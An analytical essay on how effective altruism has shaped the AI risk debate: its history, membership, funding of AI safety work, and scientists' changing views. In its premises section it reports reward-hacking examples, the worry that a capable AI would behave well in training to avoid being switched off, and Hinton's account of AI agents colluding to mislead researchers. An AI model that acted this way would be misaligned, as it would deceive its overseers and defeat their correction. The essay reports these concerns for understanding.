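# Effective altruism in the AI policy debate: its influence on how scientists and governments judge AI risk

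## What effective altruism is and how it came to work on AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and calculation, how to do the most good with their money and time. It took shape in the late 2000s, largely among philosophers at Oxford and a few young people from American finance, and its first cause was poverty in poor countries. Many of its members now work on advanced artificial intelligence because they think AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Through that work, the fairly small movement has become involved in arguments over AI law, and in the autumn of 2026 it became a target of the Trump administration.

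William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism (EA), led the drafting of the closest thing EA has to an official definition, for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main support organisation. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) defines EA as trying to find out, using evidence and reason, "how to benefit others as much as possible", and acting on the answer. He adds a stricter version for philosophers, in which people doing EA look for the use of a given amount of money or time that does the most good. They tentatively understand "good" in an impartial and welfarist sense, meaning that only wellbeing counts and everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

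MacAskill insists that effective altruism is a project and makes no moral demand. A person can take part without believing that anybody has a duty to give, and in a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no mention of sacrifice in the definition. The definition is deliberately loose so that people of almost any moral outlook can join, which also makes it hard to say who has joined.

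Effective altruism starts from a moral argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972, before the movement existed. As AFP retells it, reasonable people agree that it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people who can spare the money should give up larger comforts to save lives in foreign countries.

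Two organisations put these ideas into practice. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do with their money. Evaluators at the time tended to look at overheads and executive pay instead, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP. In 2009 MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" came later, on 3 December 2011, when seventeen people involved in founding the Centre chose it by what MacAskill calls a democratic process.

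The differences these people were looking for can be very large. Dragicevic (2022), in *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism*, cites a study of more than a hundred health interventions in which $1,000 bought between 0.02 and 300 years of healthy life, with a median of 5. In another of his examples, training one guide dog in the United States costs about $40,000, which would pay, on the estimate he uses, for surgery to cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma. A donor who accepts such numbers will care much more about which cause to pick than about how moving the appeal is.

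### Ranking causes, and where AI came

Whole causes differ in the same way, and EAs compare them by scale, neglectedness and tractability. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), describes these three criteria as what separates EA from conventional philanthropy. Open Philanthropy has applied them with more money than any other grant-maker. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

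Coefficient Giving (2025) explains the tests in its announcement of the new name. Importance (its word for scale) is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, because an extra dollar usually does more when there is little other funding. Tractability is how much further progress philanthropic funding can achieve. Lead poisoning passes all three tests. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, and before 2024 it drew only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic funding. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, researchers found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 per cent.

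AI did well on these tests in the 2010s for different reasons. If an AI system could kill or disempower everyone, it would threaten all the people who might have lived later as well as everyone alive. The problem was also neglected. Coefficient Giving says it began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and that this "jumpstarted" the field. In its view, others stayed away because a company that advances AI is rewarded at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people, so competing firms spend too little on safety.

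A rough calculation shows how much this argument depends on the number of people counted. If a grant lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would save an expected 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive. GiveWell's 2021 figure for saving a life with malaria nets, which Dragicevic reproduces, was about $5,500, so the grant would be more cost-effective than nets if it cost less than $44 million. Counting a trillion future people as well would raise that break-even price above $5 billion.

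Nobody can check the one-in-a-million figure, however, and the case for AI was always weakest on tractability. A blood test can show whether a programme to reduce lead exposure has worked. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal calculations for each grant are less informative when the goal is to reduce the probability of a global catastrophe, and that its staff rely on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. MacAskill defends the practice by arguing that science includes more than randomised trials, and that no trial could settle the probability of extinction over the next two centuries. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader reprinted in the Hindustan Times, argues in reply that the margins of error in such calculations are enormous, and that extinction is so dire that in crude arithmetic even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive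 today.

The objection is strong against arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of unborn people. It is much weaker if the chance of catastrophe is a few per cent within a few decades, because the risk to people now alive is then reason enough to act. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, which cannot be worked out from the three tests. EAs had to get an estimate from elsewhere, and for AI policy, where they got it and whether anyone outside the movement agrees with it matter more than the ranking does.

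### Effective altruism, longtermism, rationalism and AI safety

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. It developed within effective altruism as MacAskill and others shifted their focus from present poverty to humanity's future. Brian Berkey, of the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that it "came to play a very central role" in the movement.

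Longtermism is central to effective altruism, but not all members accept it. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, asked members whether the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, but one cluster of respondents agreed and another disagreed. The earlier *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* described its sample's views on longtermism as lukewarm.

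Worrying about AI doesn't require longtermism either. A reader of Pedersen and Moss's results pointed out that many EAs expect the danger within ten years, so their argument doesn't depend on people born a century from now. The survey team answered that respondents who rate AI highly also allocate almost twice as large a share of the movement's resources to longtermist work, and agree more with the statement about the far future. This is decent evidence that concern about AI and longtermism go together in practice. But the questionnaire's budget category was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who feared an AI disaster in 2030 would also have had to put the money there.

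The rationalist community formed separately from EA, online and in the San Francisco Bay Area, around the work of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the 2000s, before effective altruism had a name, Yudkowsky was already arguing that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone. Rationalists care first about reasoning well, especially with probabilities, and many have no particular interest in charity. AFP reports that the two groups overlap heavily in membership and ideas, and that EA's focus on AI owes much to the rationalists.

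AI safety, finally, is a field of work that aims to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of control involving advanced AI. An engineer can work in it without having any opinion about philanthropy. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledges in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis in the movement, but says that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", since global health has for years received much more money. Members also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Olvera, who has followed the movement since 2017, writes in the newsletter essay *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

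### The collapse of FTX

In its early years the movement encouraged many of its most able recruits to take highly paid jobs in finance and consulting so that they could give the money away. The best-known person to follow that path was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune for good causes. For a time he was the movement's public face and one of its most visible donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a jury convicted him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

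FTX's collapse first damaged the movement's finances. According to Pedersen and Moss, funding had grown steadily until FTX and related events reduced both the money available and the level of activity. The collapse did not affect the largest source of funding, Tuna and Moskovitz, who kept giving through Open Philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that Open Philanthropy's grants have gone to AI safety and the EA community itself, as well as to global health and animals. The movement therefore became more dependent on one couple's fortune, and its central organisation now lists a wider base of donors among its aims.

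The damage to the movement's reputation lasted longer. A fraudster had justified his wealth in the movement's own terms, and critics have quoted him ever since. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a survey of members from the winter of 2023–24, 39 per cent said they had become less engaged over the past year and 41 per cent saw a leadership vacuum. People who had already left were unlikely to have answered, so the true loss may have been greater. Participation in the Centre's programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, then recovered.

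### How many people, and who counts

The best recent figures on the movement's size come from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which counts people who take part in its own programmes. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) groups these participants by how deeply they are involved.

| Level of involvement | Example of what qualifies | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Clicking a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
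| Actively involved | Attending a regional EAGx conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global, the main conference series | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Making significant contributions | Holding a job the Centre classes as high-impact, after recent contact with its programmes | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

EA Global drew 2,943 individuals in 2025, up 28 per cent. The rows overlap because the Centre also counts conference attendees as explorers. Li and colleagues present the totals as a proxy for exposure to EA, but they miss people such as a donor who gives a tenth of her salary and never opens the newsletter. Ten thousand is reasonable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate of active participants.

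The latest EA Survey, from 2024, had about 1,850 respondents. Pedersen and Moss report that 35 per cent of them rated AI risks a top priority, against 30 per cent for global health and poverty, 21 per cent for animal welfare and 15 per cent for biosecurity. Respondents rated each cause separately and could give several the highest mark, so the 35 per cent may include people who rated other causes as highly as AI. Global health dominated the early surveys, as Rethink Priorities recounts in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, but support for AI has risen steadily since 2015 to a similar level.

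More engaged respondents are also more concerned about AI. The highly engaged would give 38.9 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, and the less engaged 29.7 per cent. Highly engaged members are plausibly also the most likely to take jobs in policy or at AI companies. If so, the members whom officials and scientists meet will be more preoccupied with AI than the average member. All these percentages come from volunteers, and a random sample would need a list of members to draw from. MacAskill warned that anyone could answer an earlier edition of the survey and that its results were only suggestive.

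Effective altruism (EA) has no membership list. It also has no leader or spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. A participant at the New York conference in October 2026 told AFP that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". That may well be true, but it doesn't help establish who belongs.

People and institutions with close ties to effective altruism (EA) often avoid the name. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of EA, though AFP describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with it. In 2019 MacAskill wrote that the foundation Good Ventures was committed to effective altruist principles. Six years later, Coefficient Giving, which directs most of Good Ventures' money, announced its new name and described its methods at length without using the words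 "effective altruism". It said it had changed its name because it wanted to work with more donors, and it did not disavow the movement. Still, a count of only those who call themselves effective altruists would leave out the movement's largest funder.

A count of effective altruists can just as easily include too many people. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* names Peter Thiel and Elon Musk among the rich men who have embraced and funded parts of the movement, but acknowledges that their giving does not fit its philosophy very well. A researcher may take a grant from an EA funder, or go to one conference out of curiosity, and share none of the movement's views. A broad count suits critics better than sympathisers, and both can find facts to support the count they prefer.

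For that reason, the term "EA-linked" always appears here with the kind of link, which may be a person's own description of themselves, funding, employment, or attendance at the movement's events. These links can be checked, but they don't establish what a person believes about AI or why.

The movement's ten thousand people are too few, compared with everyone who studies, builds and regulates AI, to have changed what scientists and officials think of its dangers through numbers alone. If they have had an influence, it may have come through arguments that persuaded outsiders, money for research and advocacy, jobs in government, or work inside AI companies.

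## How the case for AI risk reached scientists, and whether it needs effective altruism

The argument that thinking machines could escape human control is sixty years older than effective altruism. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that machines able to think would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that if people set a machine working and cannot interfere with it, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better one. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to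 tell them how to control it.

Those remarks contain most of the later argument, but no research programme followed from them. For decades, few computer scientists worried about programs becoming too capable, because they were still struggling to make programs that did anything useful.

The people who took up the argument were mostly outside the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist writer, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and spent the following years working on how to give a very capable AI the right goals. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) quotes an essay in which Yudkowsky warned that assuming such an AI will be friendly "implies an obvious path to global catastrophe". The essay appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book co-edited by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

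Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the fullest academic version of the argument. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very clever system could pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one. He also argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its instructions. By then EA had a name, and its founders were Bostrom's colleagues and neighbours in Oxford. But he had been writing about human extinction since 2002, so the movement could spread ideas he had already developed.

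The research field stayed small for years afterwards. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) called AI safety a "nascent" community without an independent conference. They named Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as its high-profile endorsers, and noted that philanthropic organisations concerned with existential risk had taken an interest.

### What changed Russell's, Bengio's and Hinton's minds

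Russell, a professor at Berkeley, came to the question through his own field. The first edition of the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, already asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls a 2013 lecture in London in which he proposed that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in humanity's future. His central worry in the book, which he takes from Wiener, is that a machine may do exactly what we asked for and not what we wanted. EA plays no part in this account. Brownell points out that Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds have both funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell set up in 2016. That money enlarged his research, but he had already been giving warnings for three years when he set up the center.

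Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. His *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, describes in detail how he changed his mind about AI risk. He had read a preprint of Russell's book and understood the argument "intellectually", but continued his work much as before. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before then.

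When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. GPT-4, released that spring, was clearly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had expected to require new ideas. As far as he could tell, its makers had mainly added computing power, training time and data. He had spent more than two years working on a method that might close the remaining gap. He shortened his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT that took him all winter and much of the spring to absorb.

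Bengio does not mention effective altruism in this account. He told Brownell that he does not identify as an effective altruist, but did not address her question about how far EA and related philosophies had influenced him. Some EA-linked work had reached him. He credits Allan Dafoe, whose centre for AI governance at Oxford had funding from Open Philanthropy, with the point that caution means different things in science and in decision-making. The example is from 1939, when Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume the reaction would happen and prepare for it.

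Hinton also attributed his change of mind to the technology. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he told a conference at MIT that he had recently revised his view of how well these systems could reason (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). He told the BBC that digital intelligence is very different from ours, comparing it to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns (Slovenske novice, *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*). Bengio found this persuasive, noting that speech carries about 39 bits a second, while computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster.

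Some observers still saw effective altruism's influence in Hinton's warnings. Stieler, in *The ideology behind Geoffrey Hinton's warnings*, wrote in 2023 that Hinton was using terms and ideas from the movement, such as "existential threat" and the claim that an intelligent AI will manipulate people to reach its goals. This view has some support, because Hinton's more recent examples are close to Bostrom's. In one, reported in Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide works out that getting rid of people would be an efficient way to do it. Hinton may well have taken the form of the argument from that literature, directly or at second hand. But anyone who spoke about AI risk in 2023 was likely to use Bostrom's vocabulary, so the vocabulary is poor evidence of what persuaded him.

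Bengio's case is the most informative of the three because he read the argument in a book in 2019 and it did not change his mind. The difference by 2023 was the performance of AI systems. People do not always know what influenced them, and the book drew on Bostrom as well as Wiener. Still, if the movement's persuasion had been the main cause, one would expect him to have changed his mind when he read the book, not three years later, after a chatbot appeared.

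### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

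The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists a wide range of signatories. They include Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as Russell, Norvig and professors from Chinese universities. Specialists in pandemics and climate change also signed, as did a former president of Estonia. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

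Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton, also signed. Sutton took the opposite view and had already declined to sign an earlier letter, from the Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and was unimpressed. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he told Brownell.

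Effective altruism had much closer ties to the statement's organisers than to its signatories. Open Philanthropy had funded both the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which helped to recruit signatories. The Institute told Brownell that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with EA. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement to an online forum, the organisers openly said they hoped to move the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people can discuss. Sutton used the same phrase to complain about them.

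Scientists could sign such letters without sharing the organisers' outlook. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed the letter calling for a pause because he was worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data. He refused to sign the extinction statement, whose comparison with pandemics he found manipulative. The warnings of that spring made Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has quarrelled with Hinton for years over how AI works, more concerned. Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he and Hinton still differed on the technical details but now agreed that the risk was serious.

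People inside the movement claim a larger role for it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the EA Global conference in New York, told AFP in the autumn of 2026 that "without those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. He said he had been sceptical, and even a little put off, when AI became a major EA cause.

Taken literally, the remark is wrong. Russell was asking the question in the 1990s, and GPT-4 would very likely have alarmed Hinton even if effective altruism had never existed. A weaker version is plausible. Without the movement, the same scientists would probably have been alarmed at about the same time, but with less research to draw on and a smaller audience. When Bengio looked for work on AI safety in early 2023, a literature already existed, and when he and Hinton wanted to speak publicly, a funded organisation had a one-sentence statement ready for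 them to sign. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a Canadian campaigner who has had EA-linked grants, told Brownell that the open letters played a huge role in changing the conversation.

### What the argument assumes

Most of the premises in the case for AI risk are not about morality. The premises need checking because scientists could have accepted an argument that only works for people with unusual moral views, whoever brought it to them.

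| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems much more capable than people may arrive within a few decades | Empirical | Progress that levels off well below human ability |
| Developers may fail to give those systems the goals they intend | Empirical | A training method that reliably produces the intended goals |
| People may be unable to stop or correct a system that goes wrong | Empirical | Oversight that works on systems cleverer than their overseers |
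| A real chance of mass death is worth a considerable cost to prevent | Moral | A reason to accept that risk for the sake of AI's benefits |

Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, relies on a similar mixture of technical claims and value judgement. He writes that superhuman abilities could arise in a few years, though they could also take decades, and that digital systems have advantages over biological ones. He adds that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention when the possible harm is so large. This last claim is a value judgement that computer science cannot settle.

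The part of the case for AI risk with the best evidence is that systems can learn goals their developers didn't intend. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs, and the score may not capture what they meant. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* collects several examples. One program learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another exploited the position of a camera so that a robot hand appeared to human evaluators to be completing its task. Researchers trained a third to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, and it kept heading right when they moved the coin.

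These failures were harmless because people could switch the programs off. The worry is that a more capable system could work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal, and would therefore behave well in training until it no longer had to. Shulman and Thornley explain that competition makes this worse, because the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. In 2026 Hinton pointed to a real incident at Hugging Face. According to Mint, he said that AI agents had collaborated and tried to mislead researchers about what they were doing.

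But the argument is about systems that do not exist yet, and sceptics have good reason to stress this. Aidan Gomez, who helped to invent the transformer design behind today's chatbots, told O'Brien in 2023 that such fears rely on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Even the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, says that today's deployed systems could not take control of humanity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. People who reject the case for AI risk usually dispute its predictions about future systems, and they can share every moral belief of the people who accept it.

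The moral premise is ordinary. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* reports that when The Telegraph asked Hinton whether he feared the future of AI, he answered "Yes, because I have children". Bengio writes about his 20-month-old grandson. He told Robert Wiblin, whose podcast belongs to the EA-founded careers charity 80,000 Hours, that he wants his children to have a future and a democracy to live in, and that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly is unacceptable to him. Such concern for one's own family is much more common than the impartiality effective altruists aim for.

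### Two ways to count the lives

Longtermism does make a difference to how much the risk matters, and the difference is enormous. Bostrom estimated, on assumptions he regarded as conservative, that an existential catastrophe would cost more than 10^16 future lives, leaving out any who might live in space or as software. Suppose that some measure cuts the probability of such a catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point:

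10^-6 × 10^-2 × 10^16 = 10^8 expected lives

That makes a change in probability too small ever to detect worth a hundred million lives. Numbers like these would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who quotes Bostrom's passage, argues that such estimates are inflated, partly because preventing extinction this century does not prevent it in the next. If the risk were 20 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries after this one. At ten billion lives a century, that is 40 billion future lives. With the people alive today included, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would be worth about 500 expected lives. To reach a hundred million, one has to assume that the danger is temporary and that humanity will be very safe afterwards.

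An American official would do a different calculation. US agencies price safety by what people will pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to save one expected life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, gives $14.2 million as the current official figure.

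Now take a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and a measure that cuts its probability by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the 330 million people living in the United States:

0.001 × 330 million = 330,000 expected lives

330,000 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.7 trillion

This calculation leaves out future generations and foreigners. A regulator would use the same method to assess a new rule on car brakes.

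Shulman and Thornley work out a more careful version and base a theory of policy on it. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in it is at least five in nine. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the department's range for 2021, which gives a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays at once but gets the benefit only after ten years, so they discount the total at 7 per cent a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. A ten-year package of measures on pandemics, nuclear war and AI would cost less than $400 billion. About four-fifths of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

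Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermism should have only a limited role in government policy. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify heavy taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept such sacrifices. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends far more spending than governments undertake. They think following it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strict longtermist policy, because the best measures are justified under both approaches and further measures add less and less. Longtermists could still persuade their fellow citizens to pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. A contribution of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

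Shulman and Thornley both list affiliations with EA-linked organizations. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Thornley was at the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. They have an obvious interest in an argument that outsiders can accept. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the Department of Transportation has used its underlying moral assumption for years.

### Everything depends on the probability

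The argument's weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley do not derive. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. Whether it is low depends on how much risk there was to begin with, since a policy cannot remove more risk than exists.

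Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates mainly from Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Combined, these give about 17 per cent for the century, or 1.85 per cent for the next decade. The calculation therefore still draws on effective altruism, through Ord's estimates. Shulman and Thornley admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative, but reply that their conclusion often requires only that the risk exceed some low value.

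How low can be worked out from their own most cautious assumptions, under which a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion.

| Cost over ten years | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 billion, their upper allowance for AI safety and governance | about 1 in 65,000 |
| $400 billion, their ceiling for the whole package | about 1 in 1,600 |
| $1 trillion | about 1 in 650 |

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundredth of what Ord's figure implies, could still support spending the $10 billion if it removed about 15 per cent of the risk. If the chance were one in a million, the spending would be a waste even if it eliminated the risk.

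The scientists who give such probabilities do not claim that they are precise. Hinton told BBC Newsnight in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. IBTimes Australia reports that he has also said anybody who offers a figure like that is "really just making a wild guess". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, objected that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it. In a Guardian interview that the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika retold in October 2026, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and that he meant the figure only to convey that the risk is serious.

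Huang is right that the figure is not a measurement, but an estimate of zero is not one either, and a government has to act on some estimate even if it never writes one down. Hinton's bus comparison works only for someone who already accepts something like his number, because people refuse a bus that has a 10 per cent chance of crashing but board one with a chance of one in a million. Staying off a bus is also a small sacrifice. Research grants and safety tests are cheap by the standards of a national budget, so a modest probability is enough to justify them. A long halt to the development of advanced AI would sacrifice far more, including whatever cures and conveniences the delayed systems would have brought. Justifying it would take either a much higher estimate of the danger or good evidence that halting would remove most of it.

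## Who pays for AI safety research and advocacy

Much of the AI safety research that Bengio found in early 2023 existed because philanthropists had paid for it. The subject had no dedicated degree courses and few university posts, so people who wanted to work on it needed outside funding for their salaries. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff estimate that the sector's grants on AI risk totaled $330 million by 2023. The grants paid for conferences, fellowships and the training of young researchers. They also kept older institutes, such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, running and helped start new ones. Campos and Schiff consider this money extremely important to the field.

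Spending has since risen fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than Campos and Schiff's total for all the years up to 2023. The recent figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), so they may leave out some grants for policy work.

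The foundation says it is hurrying because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. It also expects many new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to spend the money well by the time those donors arrive.

### The other funders

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest posted on the movement's online forum in the summer of 2026, collects figures for the rest of the field, many of them guesses. The forecast for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, was made by doubling six months of growth in a total on Longview's website. In the table below, Coefficient Giving's figures are its own and the others come from the bulletin.

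| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Connection to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Grew out of GiveWell; the movement's largest funder |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Began as Effective Giving UK |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Shares projects with EA funders |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | None known |
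| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million | None known; owns a large stake in OpenAI |

The bulletin's list adds up to about $550 million for 2025, with some money counted twice where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70 per cent of the total. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, its spending will nearly triple, but its share will fall below 60 per cent.

The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI spending at $400 million, about $50 million more than the foundation's own figure. Its compiler added up public grants from two of the foundation's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Critics would overstate the figure much more if they counted all the foundation's giving as AI money. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says the foundation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, so AI accounted for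 about a third. Coefficient Giving also reports that more than $200 million of the total came from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's Good Ventures. The couple's fortune supplied most of the rest.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It made 89 grants in 2025, most of them to reduce existential risk from AI. Tallinn wants much tougher restrictions than many people in the field do, including speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches. His fund is connected to effective altruism mainly through shared projects, such as Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making scheme that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both helping to finance.

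The Future of Life Institute's links to effective altruism are weaker and older. Elon Musk gave it $10 million soon after it was founded, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, added $1.2 million in August 2015, according to the grant record on Longterm Wiki. Most of the Institute's wealth comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. The Institute valued that gift at about $665 million. It says it has received no money from Open Philanthropy since 2020, so its campaigns are poor evidence of the effects of Coefficient Giving's funding.

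### What the grants pay for

Some of the money has gone to universities and policy institutes. Open Philanthropy funded Russell's center at Berkeley and Dafoe's governance center, now called GovAI. It also paid for the launch of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with a $55 million grant. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, the think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s.

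The largest recent grants are for research outside universities. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's grant-makers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how developers can safely keep using AI systems that may be trying to deceive them. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

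Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing power and AI performance, is to get $68 million over three years, more than double what it received over the previous four. Coefficient Giving has also supported the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) how dangerous they think AI is. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is one of three people Campos and Schiff single out as shaping the field after 2015.

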